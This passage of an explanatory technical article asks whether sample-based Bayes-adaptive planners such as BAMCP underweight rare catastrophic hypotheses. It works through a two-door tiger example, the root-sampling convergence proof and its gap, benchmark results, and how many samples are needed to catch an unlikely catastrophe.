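# Do sample-based Bayes-adaptive planners underweight rare catastrophic hypotheses?

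## What does exact Bayes-optimal planning do about an unlikely catastrophe?

In reinforcement learning, an agent, usually a computer program, learns to act from rewards. Bayes-adaptive planning is a method for choosing the agent's actions when it only partly knows how its environment works. The agent starts with a set of possible descriptions of the environment and a probability for each. It updates the probabilities as evidence comes in and chooses actions by their average consequences across the whole set, weighted by probability. A disastrous description can therefore change the agent's choice even if it is improbable, provided the loss is large enough. An agent that computes the average exactly will sometimes refuse an attractive action, or investigate it first, even when it is 99% sure the action is safe. Exact computation is infeasible for most problems of practical size, so working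 planners use shortcuts. To judge whether these shortcuts make an agent less cautious, we first need to know how cautious it would be with the exact calculation.

### States, rewards and beliefs

The basic model is the Markov decision process (MDP). Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it as a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions the agent can take, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy assigns an action to each situation. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. Kaelbling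 and colleagues point out that discounting gives the same expected total as ending the run after each step with probability $1-\gamma$.

When the agent knows $T$ and $R$, standard algorithms can compute the best policy. When it does not know $T$, it faces what Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021) call the exploration-exploitation trade-off in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent makes poor decisions if it explores too little and misses out on reward if it explores too much.

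The Bayesian approach settles the trade-off by calculation. A hypothesis, or model, is one complete description of how the environment responds to actions, and the agent's belief $b$ is its probability distribution over hypotheses. After each observation, the agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave to the observation, then rescales so that the total is 1. The key step is to include the belief in the state. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, calls the pair of physical state and belief a "hyper-state" and credits the resulting formulation to a 2002 work by Duff.

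The agent does not know the true transition function, yet it can work out how hyper-states follow one another. The probability of the next physical state is the average of the models' predictions, weighted by the current belief:

$$P(s' \mid s,b,a) = \sum_m b(m)\,T_m(s,a,s')$$

Here $T_m$ is the transition function under hypothesis $m$. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, give the same formula with an integral, for a continuous range of models. Once $s'$ has arrived, Bayes' rule turns $b$ into a new belief $b'$. The result is an ordinary MDP over a far larger set of states, the Bayes-adaptive planning problem or BAMDP. The best achievable value satisfies a recursive equation, which the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states as:

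$$V^*(s,b) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,b,a)\, V^*(s',b') \Big]$$

A policy that attains this value is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected return under the agent's own belief. Guez and colleagues note that an agent that knew the true model would do at least as well. An agent whose belief gives a catastrophe zero probability will take no precautions against it, even if it plans exactly.

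Most of the caution comes from the $b'$ on the right-hand side. Because the equation evaluates each future using the belief the agent will hold by then, an action can be worth taking purely for what it reveals, which is called the value of information. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that the framework does not separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information, since most do both. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) splits the value of a situation into the expected return the agent could get from there with its initial beliefs (the value of opportunity) and the increase due to what it has learned since. Even novel information adds no value if it cannot improve a later decision.

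### The two-door game

We can apply the equation to a small example, AsymmetricTiger, which Luo, Bai and colleagues adapted from a classic puzzle in *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty*. We'll call it the two-door game. A tiger is behind the left door with probability 0.99 and behind the right door with probability 0.01. Opening the door without the tiger earns a reward of 10. Opening the door with the tiger carries a penalty of 100 if it is the left door and 10,000 if it is the right. The agent can instead listen, for a penalty of 1, and the sound indicates the correct side 85% of the time. In the paper, the game restarts after each door opening, but we use a single round without discounting to keep the arithmetic short.

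Going by the most probable state of affairs, the agent would open the right door, which is safe 99 times in 100. The average says otherwise:

$$0.99 \times 10 - 0.01 \times 10{,}000 = 9.9 - 100 = -90.1$$

The left door is worse still, with an expected value of −98.9, because the tiger is almost certainly behind it. An agent that had to choose immediately would therefore open the right door, with an expected value of −90.1. This expected loss is due entirely to the agent's uncertainty. If the agent knew where the tiger was, it could open the other door and receive 10, so perfect information would be worth 100.1.

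Listening reduces reward only slightly and indicates the tiger's side correctly with probability 0.85. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies the odds of a tiger on the right by 0.15/0.85, or 3/17, after a reassuring sound from the left, and by 17/3 after an alarming sound from the right. One of each cancels out, so the belief depends only on $n$, the number of reassuring sounds minus the number of alarming ones. The odds of a tiger on the right are $(1/99)\times(3/17)^n$, and the expected reward for opening the right door is 10 minus 10,010 times the probability that the tiger is there.

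| Net reassuring sounds | Chance of the tiger on the right | Value of opening the right door | Most that further information could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 | −90.1 | 100.1 |
| 1 | 1 in 562 | −7.81 | 17.81 |
| 2 | 1 in 3,180 | 6.85 | 3.15 |
| 3 | 1 in 18,015 | 9.44 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1 in 102,082 | 9.90 | 0.10 |

The last column shows why the agent should stop listening and open the door after three net reassuring sounds. Even perfect knowledge would then add only 0.56, and listening again would reduce the agent's reward by 1. After two, opening the door already has a positive value of 6.85, but listening further and then acting well is worth 8.01.

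The same conclusion comes out of comparing whole policies. Take the rule "open the right door when reassuring sounds lead by $k$, and the left door when alarming sounds lead by five". Counting the price of every listen, it is worth −9.1 with $k=1$, 4.0 with $k=2$, 5.1 with $k=3$ and 4.2 with $k=4$. The best policy is the one with three, and it takes about 4.3 listens on average, since some sounds mislead and the agent has to make up the lost ground. (Five is the best lead for the left door, though six would cost almost nothing extra.)

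Stopping after one listen would have been a poor choice. If the agent listens once and then opens the better door, its expected return is −22.35, including the penalty for listening. That is 67.75 better than opening a door without listening, but still a loss. Most of the value of the first sound comes from what the agent can do afterward, including listening again, so a planner has to look several steps ahead to work out what listening is worth.

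Under the best policy, the agent still opens the right door on the tiger in about 1 round in 18,000, because lowering that rate would take more listening than the avoided loss justifies. If the tiger had started on the right with probability 1 in 100,000, the expected loss from it would have been about 0.1, less than the penalty for listening once, and the Bayes-optimal agent would open the right door at once. With the original 1% chance, the agent needs a lead of two reassuring sounds before opening the door if the loss is 1,000, three if it is 10,000 and four if it is 100,000. One may call this probability-weighted caution, which means avoiding or investigating an action exactly as far as the product of the probability $p$ and the loss $L$ justifies. The hypothesis that the tiger is on the right is a rare catastrophic hypothesis, meaning one with a small probability under which some attractive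 action brings a very large or irreversible loss.

### Why a hidden tiger is the same thing as an unknown model

Strictly, the two-door game belongs to a related family of problems, partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). The agent knows all the rules but not where the tiger is. In a POMDP, the agent can't see the state directly, but it receives observations that depend on the state and holds a belief over states. Much of the experimental work on rare catastrophes uses POMDPs, so it matters that results carry over to agents that don't know the model.

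We can turn all uncertainty about the rules into uncertainty about the state by adding the true model's identity to the state as a hidden component that never changes. *Estimation and Control Using Sampling-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the same method for unknown transition probabilities. We can also treat uncertainty about the state as uncertainty about the rules. "Tiger on the left" and "tiger on the right" are then two models of the house, which differ in what they predict the agent will hear when it listens and what will happen when it opens each door. Exactly one of them is true for the whole round.

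Chadès, Carwardine and colleagues (2012) worked this out for conservation biology in *MOMDPs* and called the result a hidden model MDP. Their case was the Gouldian finch, a threatened Australian bird. Four experts each supplied a model of how a population would respond to four ways of managing threats such as fire, grazing and feral cats. The managers could see the state of the population but did not know which expert was right, and they might not be able to run replicated experiments on an endangered species to find out. In the formalism, one of the four models is true, no action can change which one it is, and the only evidence about it comes from how the population changes. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) used the term "hidden mixture" for the general construction in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*. One of $n$ environments is drawn at random before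 the agent begins, the draw stays fixed, and the whole problem is a single POMDP with $n$ copies of the original states.

The equivalence holds only if the hidden state stays fixed. If the tiger moved between rooms, the problem would still be a POMDP, but the tiger's position would no longer correspond to a fixed model that evidence gradually identifies.

### Traps

In the single-round game, opening a door ends the game, so a mistake can't affect later rounds. In longer problems, the important distinction is between errors the agent can recover from and errors it can't. A trap is a state after which the agent can no longer do as well as it could have before entering it.

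Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, observe that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that every error is recoverable. Under that assumption an algorithm can try everything, because the loss from an early disaster becomes negligible when averaged over a long enough future. In their counterexample, "Heaven or Hell", one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing distinguishes the two beforehand, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result. Some theorists avoid this difficulty by comparing the agent with a reference policy only on the states the agent reaches. By that measure, an agent in Hell does as well as the reference policy, because no action there is better than any other.

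Bayes-optimal planning evaluates a policy from the beginning, so it takes into account the futures a mistake would close off. The LessWrong post *Computational Complexity of RL with Traps* points out that standards based on diminishing regret (the shortfall against a good policy) become problematic when traps are possible, while Bayes-optimality stays well defined. Bayes-optimality still does not guarantee safety. If one action leads to Heaven and another to Hell, a Bayes-optimal agent with no evidence about which is which picks the action its prior favours and may well end up in Hell.

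A trap makes $L$ very large. An agent that receives a reward of 1 per step, with a discount factor of 0.99, has a total discounted future reward of 100, and a trap that gives no reward removes all of it. With a discount factor of 0.999, the same trap removes 1,000. The more the agent values the distant future, the more a small probability of a trap should affect its decisions.

An agent that falls into a trap also can't use what it learns from the mistake. Kaelbling and colleagues mention a robot that learns it is in a dead end by crashing. If the robot can back out, the information helps it afterwards, and a Bayes-optimal plan weighs that benefit against the damage. If the crash wrecks the robot, the information is just as accurate but can't improve any later decision. Cautious investigation therefore requires a source of evidence other than the dangerous act, such as listening at the door.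 Without one, the exact planner can only compare the average outcomes of accepting and declining the gamble, and choose between them.

### Why exact planning stops at small problems

The two-door game can be solved by hand because a single count captures the entire belief and only listening prolongs the round. Few other problems are this simple. In general, an exact planner has to search a belief tree that branches on every action and then on every possible observation, repeating this at each step down to the planning horizon. Luo and colleagues note that with $|A|$ actions, $|Z|$ observations and a depth of $D$ steps, the tree has on the order of $|A|^D|Z|^D$ nodes. In one of their test problems, a robot clears mines from a ten-by-ten field, with 9 actions and 16 possible observations. That gives 144 branches per step, and about $4\times10^{21}$ after only ten steps in a field of 100 cells.

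A faster method than searching the whole tree might exist, but complexity theory gives reason to doubt that it would be efficient in general. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that the partially observed version of the problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly enormous time, and its complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones. When the state is fully observed and the rules are known, algorithms can find the best policy in polynomial time, which grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that, even with unlimited preparation beforehand, an agent in the partially observed case would most likely have no efficient way to carry out the optimal policy.

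Chadès and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, planning with a hidden model that never changes is no easier than planning with a hidden state that does. Their proof starts from a problem known to be PSPACE-hard, in which a player has a list of possible worlds, a menu of questions with partly random answers, and a fixed number of questions in which to identify the true world. They rewrite any such problem as a hidden model MDP with the same best score. The problem is in effect the two-door game with many doors and many ways of listening, and the hard part is choosing which question to ask next given all the answers so far.

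Bovy and colleagues report that the planning problem drops from PSPACE-complete to NP-complete if transitions and observations are both deterministic, even when the true model is hidden among a mixture of deterministic ones. NP-complete problems still have no known polynomial-time solution. For agents facing traps, *Computational Complexity of RL with Traps* reports that planning is NP-hard even with deterministic hypotheses, and that approximating the optimum beyond a certain accuracy is hard too. The same post notes that if there are no traps, an agent can approach Bayes-optimal performance in the long run with a much simpler procedure, drawing one model from its belief and acting as if it were true. If there are traps, an agent that does this will eventually enter one, so the simpler procedure loses its guarantee in the cases where caution matters most.

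These are all worst-case results, so they do not show that any particular problem is hard. However, *EUBRL* (2025) names two obstacles in practice: the combined space of states and beliefs can be too large to enumerate, and the agent has to recalculate its belief whenever it meets a new state. *VariBASed* (de Vries, He and colleagues, 2026) also describes both computing the belief and planning with it as typically intractable, and offers a faster approximation of the two together.

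Practical planners reduce computation in three ways, often in combination. First, they sample a finite number of models instead of averaging over all of them. For each simulated future, the planner of Guez and colleagues draws one model from the current belief and keeps it until that simulation ends. Second, planners shorten the horizon by stopping the tree after a set number of steps and estimating the value of everything beyond. Third, they simplify the belief by tracking a limited set of possibilities, fitting a convenient family of distributions, or holding the belief fixed while planning. *EUBRL* describes planning with a fixed belief as the "mean MDP", in which the planner averages all the models into one and solves that. In the two-door game, such a planner would treat listening as an action with a reward of −1 that leaves its belief unchanged. If it has to open a door eventually,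 its best plan is to open the right one immediately, for an expected return of −90.1.

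## How does root sampling work, and what does its convergence proof promise?

A planner can avoid the mistake of the mean MDP by drawing a separate model for each simulated future, which takes far less computation than the exact calculation. Guez and colleagues call this technique root sampling and used it to build Bayes-adaptive Monte Carlo planning (BAMCP). They also gave a proof that the planner's decisions approach Bayes-optimality as the number of simulations grows without limit. If the proof is correct, a rare catastrophic hypothesis eventually gets its full weight, but the proof doesn't specify how many simulations are enough.

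### From tree search to BAMCP

Monte Carlo tree search estimates the value of each action by simulating many futures and averaging the results. It stores the averages in a tree whose root is the present situation and whose branches are possible actions and outcomes. Unlike an exact planner, it grows only the parts of the tree that its simulations visit, so its estimates depend heavily on which actions the simulations try.

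In 2006, Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, proposed a rule for this choice, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees). At each decision point, the simulation takes the action $a$ with the highest score:

$$Q(h,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(h,a)}}$$

Here $h$ is the history up to that point, and $Q(h,a)$ is the average return of the earlier simulations that took action $a$ there. $N(h)$ is the number of visits to the point, and $N(h,a)$ is the number of times the search chose $a$ there. The second term is a bonus that grows slowly while the search chooses other actions and shrinks each time it chooses $a$, so the search always returns to every action eventually. The exploration constant $c$ scales the bonus.

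UCT assumes that the agent can see the state. *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010) extended it to hidden states with an algorithm called POMCP (partially observable Monte Carlo planning), which is the source of root sampling. Each simulation draws a hidden state from the belief and runs a simulator from there. POMCP records the return in the tree under the simulated actions and observations, which are all the agent would have seen. It needs only a simulator that can produce examples, not formulas for the probabilities. Silver and Veness ran it on a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{56}$ states.

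In BAMCP, the hidden item is the model. One simulation runs as follows:

1. Draw a model $m$ from the current belief.
2. Starting at the root, choose actions by the UCT rule. After each action, draw the next state from $T_m$ and move to the node for the lengthened history.
3. On reaching a history that is not yet in the tree, add a node for it.
4. From the new node, follow a simple default policy, still in model $m$, until the discount factor makes further rewards negligible. This part is the rollout.
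5. Add up the discounted rewards and update the average $Q$ of every action on the path through the tree.

When the sample budget runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average return at the root. It then observes what happens, updates its belief by Bayes' rule and starts a new search.

In the two-door game, about 99 simulations in 100 draw "tiger on the left", and those that open the right-hand door receive 10. The remaining simulation draws "tiger on the right" and receives −10,000 if it opens that door. The planner averages these returns together because the simulations followed the same visible history.

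Guez and colleagues used a rollout policy that acts at random half the time and otherwise takes the action that has worked best in the agent's real experience. This steers rollouts toward places where the agent has already found rewards. Each rollout still takes place in the sampled model, so if that model contains a disaster on the rollout's path, the average includes it.

A complete model of a large environment is a long list of transition probabilities, and one simulation uses only a few of them. BAMCP therefore draws each probability only when the simulation first uses it, taking into account those it has already drawn. This lazy sampling gives the same results as drawing the whole model at the start. It made the planner 35 times faster in a maze with 264 states, and the planner couldn't run without it in an environment with infinitely many states.

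### How the tree filters the models

BAMCP never updates its belief during a simulation. After a simulated sound from behind the left door, the simulation continues with the model it started with, so it is not obvious how the search could infer that the sound makes the right door safer.

The answer lies in which simulations arrive at which node. Suppose the planner runs 10,000 simulations of the two-door game and all of them begin by listening three times. A sound from the left is likely if the tiger is on the left and unlikely if it is on the right, so the simulations that hear one are mostly those with the tiger on the left. The expected numbers are:

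| Sounds heard so far | Simulations with the tiger on the left | Simulations with the tiger on the right | Share with the tiger on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,900 | 100 | 1 in 100 |
| One from the left | 8,415 | 15 | 1 in 562 |
| Two from the left | 7,153 | 2.25 | 1 in 3,180 |
| Three from the left | 6,080 | 0.34 | 1 in 18,015 |

The last column matches the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for the same evidence. The planner never applied the rule inside the tree, because sorting the simulations into branches produced the same probabilities.

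Guez and colleagues proved that this holds in general. A model $m$ reaches the node for history $h$, action $a$ and next state $s'$ only if it first reached $h$ and then produced $s'$, which it does with probability $T_m(s,a,s')$. Its share at the new node is therefore proportional to

$$P(m \mid h)\; T_m(s,a,s')$$

which is Bayes' rule. The shares are correct at the root, since the planner draws from the belief there, so by induction they are correct at every node below.

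*Bayes-Adaptive Simulation-based Search with Value Function Approximation* (Guez, Heess and colleagues, 2014) gave a shorter proof that also covers continuous states and actions. The probability of a future is the sum, over all models, of the model's probability times the probability of that future under the model. A planner can sample a future step by step, updating its belief after each step, or it can draw one model at the start and simulate the whole future with it. Any given future is equally likely under both methods.

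Root sampling therefore has no built-in tendency to favour likely or harmless models. If BAMCP gives a rare catastrophe too little weight, the cause must be the number of simulations or how the search distributes them. An experiment in *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Katt, Oliehoek and Amato, 2018) fits this. The paper extended POMCP to agents that don't know the rules and can't see the state, and tested several versions on the tiger problem, some with root sampling of the model and some without. The scores fell into three separate groups, for 100, 1,000 and 10,000 simulations, and within each group all the versions scored about the same.

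The lemma's one condition is that the choice of action must not depend on the sampled model. This holds automatically inside the tree, because every simulation at a node uses the same averages. Rollouts could violate it, however. Guez and colleagues mention rollout policies that depend on the sampled model as a possible refinement, though these usually take more computing. In the two-door game, such a policy could use the tiger's location in the sampled model to open the other door every time, for a return of 10. The estimate would then leave out the catastrophe, even if the planner had sampled the dangerous model in exactly the right proportion.

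The lemma also concerns expected proportions. The last row of the table gives an expected 0.34 dangerous simulations, but an actual search usually has none at that node.

### The convergence theorem

Guez and colleagues proved that, for a suitable exploration constant, BAMCP's estimate of the root's value converges in probability to within $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the Bayes-optimal value. This means that the chance of the estimate missing that range by more than any given margin approaches zero as the number of simulations grows. The $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ term allows for the distant rewards that the planner cuts off, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ reduces it.

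As an example of a suitable constant, they give

$$c > \frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. The right-hand side is the most that an agent could collect by receiving the largest reward at every step forever. For a problem with penalties, it makes sense to count the largest loss as well, since the bonus has to be big enough to make the search retry an action after a very bad result. With a loss of 10,000 and a discount factor of 0.95, $c$ would have to exceed 200,000.

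In practice, planners often use a much smaller $c$. Guez and colleagues set $c=3$ in their benchmark experiments, although their own example would call for a value above 60 in the maze, where the largest reward is 3. They reported similar results with 0.5, 1 and 5. Silver and Veness set $c$ to the difference between the highest and lowest returns they saw in trial runs. If the trial runs never included the catastrophe, this difference would be far too small. Katt and colleagues set $c$ to the full range of rewards multiplied by the number of steps, which accounts for the worst loss even if it has not occurred in a simulation.

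If the theorem holds, root sampling preserves the weight of a rare hypothesis in the limit. With a 1% chance of losing 10,000 behind the right door, the door's estimated value converges to the exact value of −90.1. However, the agent has to act after a finite number of simulations. Under the theorem, the bias of the estimate falls in proportion to $\log N / N$ once $N$, the number of visits to the root, is large enough. The theorem doesn't specify how large, and the constant in front of $\log N / N$ depends on the problem. Guez and colleagues acknowledge that UCT has no finite-time regret bounds and can go wrong for a long time in some environments.

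Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, constructed such an environment. The agent moves along a chain and can stop at any step. In a chain of length 10, stopping at the first step gives a reward of 0.9, at the second 0.8, and so on down to 0 at the last, but going all the way to the end gives 1. Nothing is random or hidden, yet UCT keeps returning to the early stops because everything it first finds further along is worse. The number of simulations it needs to find the best reward grows as a tower of exponentials, $\exp(\exp(\cdots))$, with roughly one level per step of the chain. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an oversight in the original proof and confirmed the result.

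The chain is a worst case, and most problems aren't arranged to mislead the search in this way. Even there, UCT eventually finds the best reward, so the chain is consistent with a theorem about the limit. But a user can't infer from a guarantee of eventual convergence whether 10,000 simulations are enough or whether the planner needs $10^{100}$.

### The gap in the UCT analysis

BAMCP's theorem has two parts. The first, the filtering lemma, shows that root sampling produces the same simulations as a search with full belief updates. The second is the claim that such a search converges. Guez and colleagues relied on the 2006 analysis of UCT for this claim, as did Silver and Veness. Katt and colleagues relied on Silver and Veness.

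Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found a gap in the original UCT proof. At the bottom of the tree, an action's returns are independent draws from a fixed distribution, so the chance of a badly wrong average falls exponentially as the draws accumulate. The logarithm in the UCT rule suits this situation. Higher up, the returns depend on the search below, which changes as it proceeds, so they are neither independent nor drawn from a fixed distribution. The proof derives exponential concentration there too, using a lemma that requires a kind of independence the returns don't have. Shah and colleagues conclude that the proof of the main theorem is incorrect as stated. They also cite earlier work showing that even for a single decision with independent rewards, the regret of this type of rule concentrates only polynomially, much more slowly than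 exponentially.

Their repair was to change the bonus. If the search has visited a node $t$ times and tried an action there $s$ times, the new bonus is proportional to $t^{1/4}/s^{1/2}$ instead of $\sqrt{\log t}/s^{1/2}$. After 10,000 visits, the numerator is 10 instead of about 3, so the search goes back to neglected actions more often. With this bonus, they proved that the expected error after $n$ simulations of a tree of depth $H$ is at most

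$$\gamma^H\varepsilon_0 + O(n^{-1/2})$$

where $\varepsilon_0$ is the error in the values the planner assigns to the ends of the branches.

Shah and colleagues assumed that each action has only one possible outcome. That excludes Bayes-adaptive planning, where outcomes are uncertain to the agent even if every model is deterministic. *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (Cömer, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to random outcomes with fixed probabilities. In a tree of histories, the belief fixes the probability of each outcome, so a Bayes-adaptive problem with bounded rewards, a fixed depth and finitely many outcomes appears to qualify. *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Dam, Maillard and Kaufmann, 2024) also proved convergence with random outcomes, for a search that combines returns by a power mean.

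All three results are for modified algorithms. BAMCP as published uses the logarithmic bonus, and *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) still calls the convergence guarantees for that bonus unclear. The criticism applies to the proof and doesn't show that BAMCP converges to the wrong answer. Someone who wants a limit guarantee with a sound proof should use one of the modified bonuses.

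The repaired theorems come closer to giving a finite simulation budget. Cömer and colleagues explain that a user who can estimate the gap in value between the best and second-best actions can calculate suitable constants, and then the number of simulations needed for a near-optimal answer with a chosen probability. This gap is hard to estimate when the catastrophe is rare, because the user would already have to know roughly how much the dangerous hypothesis matters. In the two-door game, for example, after three net reassuring sounds, opening the door is better than listening again by only about 0.8, while the rewards range from −10,000 to 10. The budget could also be enormous, since Orseau and Munos show that a polynomial variant of UCT has doubly exponential regret on the same chain.

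### What the benchmark scores can show

Guez and colleagues tested BAMCP on four standard tasks, using 10 to 10,000 simulations per action. Double-loop has nine states and two actions. Two of the tasks are grids with a single rewarding square opposite the starting point, where the agent's moves sometimes fail. In Dearden's maze, the agent collects up to three flags and receives one unit of reward for each flag it delivers. Each score is the total reward over a run, with the method at its best setting within a time limit.

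| Task | Steps | BAMCP | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-loop | 1,000 | 387.6 ± 1.5 | 386 ± 0 |
| 5×5 grid | 1,000 | 72.9 ± 3 | 67.5 ± 3 |
| 10×10 grid | 2,000 | 32.7 ± 3 | 21.8 ± 2 |
| Dearden's maze | 20,000 | 965.2 ± 73 | 817.6 ± 29 |

BAMCP came first on all four tasks with the same exploration constant, while several other algorithms needed separate tuning for each task. The maze score of 817.6 comes from an earlier paper that gave no computing times, so that comparison is looser than the others.

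None of the four tasks contains a rare severe loss. The worst an agent can do is fail to collect rewards. The task descriptions include no penalties, and Guez and colleagues always set the lower limit on values to 0 for a comparison planner that needs one.

This limits what the scores can show about caution. Suppose every possible total return lies between 0 and $V$. An agent that ignores a hypothesis of probability $p$, but otherwise plans perfectly, loses at most $pV$ on average, because at worst it gives up all of $V$ when that hypothesis is true. For a 1% hypothesis, the average loss is at most 1% of the largest possible return. On the 5×5 grid, the margin of error is about 4% of BAMCP's score, so a loss of that size would be hard to see. In the two-door game, by contrast, an agent that ignores the 1% hypothesis opens the right door immediately, with an expected return of −90.1 instead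 of the 5.1 it could have had. High scores on the four tasks are good evidence that BAMCP explores efficiently, but a planner that ignored every unlikely hypothesis could have scored almost as well.

The fifth task was an infinite grid in which each row and column had a hidden richness, and the probability that a square held a reward of 1 was its row's richness times its column's. Finding a reward was therefore evidence about every other square in the same row and column. Updating such a belief exactly is impractical, so BAMCP sampled its models approximately, which it had to do only at the root. It collected more reward with more planning time, and more with a correct prior than with one that swapped rows and columns. Root sampling can therefore work with a detailed prior, and a designer could write a rare catastrophe into such a prior. But the rewards in this task were again 0 or 1. The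 Bayes-optimal policy is also unknown, so the scores can't show how close BAMCP came to it.

The Gittins index gives the Bayes-optimal choice in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards, so BAMCP's choices can be compared with the exact answer. Guez and colleagues had BAMCP choose between a sure reward of 0.5 and an uncertain option that yields 1 with unknown probability. BAMCP approached the right decisions as the budget grew, but slowly where the two options were nearly equal. In one such case, the uncertain option was worth 10.088 and the sure one 10.0836, a difference of less than 0.05%.

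In a task like this, the wrong choice in a close decision lowers expected return by almost nothing. Where a catastrophe is possible, even a fairly close decision can greatly change how often it happens. In the two-door game, an agent that opens the right door after two net reassuring sounds instead of three loses only 1.16 in expected return, but its chance of meeting the tiger there rises from 1 in 18,015 to 1 in 3,180. By the standard of probability-weighted caution, this is a small error, because the expected loss already includes the risk of the tiger. Someone who cares about the frequency of disasters for its own sake would judge it more harshly.

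Some related experiments did include losses. In Silver and Veness's Pac-Man task, the player gains 10 points for eating a food pellet and loses 100 for being caught by a ghost, which ends the game. Without any specialist knowledge, POMCP averaged 260 points, against 130 for a planner that used rollouts alone. But every game has four ghosts, so the danger would appear repeatedly in any reasonable number of simulations.

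In 2014, Guez, Heess and colleagues gave BAMCP a harder problem, in which an agent has to swing a pendulum upright without knowing how it responds to force. In one version, the reward for holding it upright is either 1 or −1 per step, with equal probability, and the agent has to plan for finding out which. With 15,000 simulations per decision, BAMCP balanced the pendulum within 20 seconds in about 35% of runs. A planner that shared what it learned between similar histories did so in more than 80%. Guez and colleagues point out that BAMCP stores a separate value for each history, so the number of simulations it needs grows exponentially with the depth of the search. If the negative reward had a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.5, only a fiftieth as many simulations would include it.

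## How many samples does it take before an unlikely catastrophe affects the plan?

A planner that samples models can't guard against a danger that appears in none of them. Suppose a hypothesis has probability $p$ and the planner draws $N$ models independently from its belief. Each draw avoids the hypothesis with probability $1-p$, so the chance that all of them avoid it is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-Np}$$

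The table gives this chance for three budgets that researchers have used. Guez and colleagues allowed BAMCP up to 10,000 simulations per decision and compared it with a planner that used at most 32 sampled models. In *DESPOT*, Ye, Somani and colleagues (2016) used a budget of 500 in most tests of the planner of the same name.

| Probability of the hypothesis | Missed by 32 draws | Missed by 500 draws | Missed by 10,000 draws |
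|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 72% | 0.7% | practically never |
| 0.001 | 97% | 61% | 0.005% |
| 0.0001 | 99.7% | 95% | 37% |

When $p$ is small, the chance that all $N$ samples miss a hypothesis of probability $p$ depends almost entirely on the product $Np$. The chance is about 37% when $N = 1/p$. Reducing it to 5% takes about $3/p$ samples, and reducing it to 1% takes about $4.6/p$.

These figures are calculations, as are all later figures for the two-door game unless an experiment is named. They assume that the planner's belief is correct, its draws are independent, and every draw tests the risky action. The last assumption favors tree search, which divides its simulations unevenly among the actions.

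### Right on average, wrong in most runs

Missing a hypothesis is compatible with an unbiased estimate. Take a fixed plan, "open the right door now", and let the planner estimate its value from 32 draws at the start of the two-door game. The true value is −90.1. The planner's estimate depends only on how many of the 32 draws put the tiger on the right:

| Draws with the tiger on the right | Chance | Estimated value of opening |
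|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.5% | 10 |
| 1 | 23.4% | −303 |
| 2 or more | 4.1% | −616 or worse |

The average of these estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly −90.1, but no single run produces an estimate near that value. Nearly three runs in four draw no catastrophic hypothesis, and the rest overestimate the danger at least threefold. The estimate is therefore unbiased, even though most runs underestimate the danger. Most runs will underestimate it whenever $Np$ is below about 0.7, because more than half then draw no catastrophic hypothesis.

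An agent acts on a single planning run rather than an average over many. If that run leads it to open the door, the exaggerated estimates it would have formed in other runs don't help.

People who learn about risks from a few draws behave similarly. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) describes an experiment in which 100 students chose between simple gambles. Half read the odds, and the other half clicked buttons to sample outcomes as often as they liked. The samplers stopped after a median of 15 draws, and 78% of them had seen the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. One problem offered a sure loss of 3 or a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was chosen by 36% of those who read the odds and 72% of those who sampled. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience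 Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) covered more than 70,000 such choices and found that small samples were the largest cause of the difference between the two groups. But the difference persisted when sampling error was practically absent, so missed draws don't fully explain it.

### How many draws a decision needs

A common measure of accuracy for rare events is the relative error, the standard deviation of the estimated probability divided by the true probability. Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, derive it for a robot that estimates its chance of hitting an obstacle by simulating its path repeatedly. For small $p$ it is

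$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}}{p} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}$$

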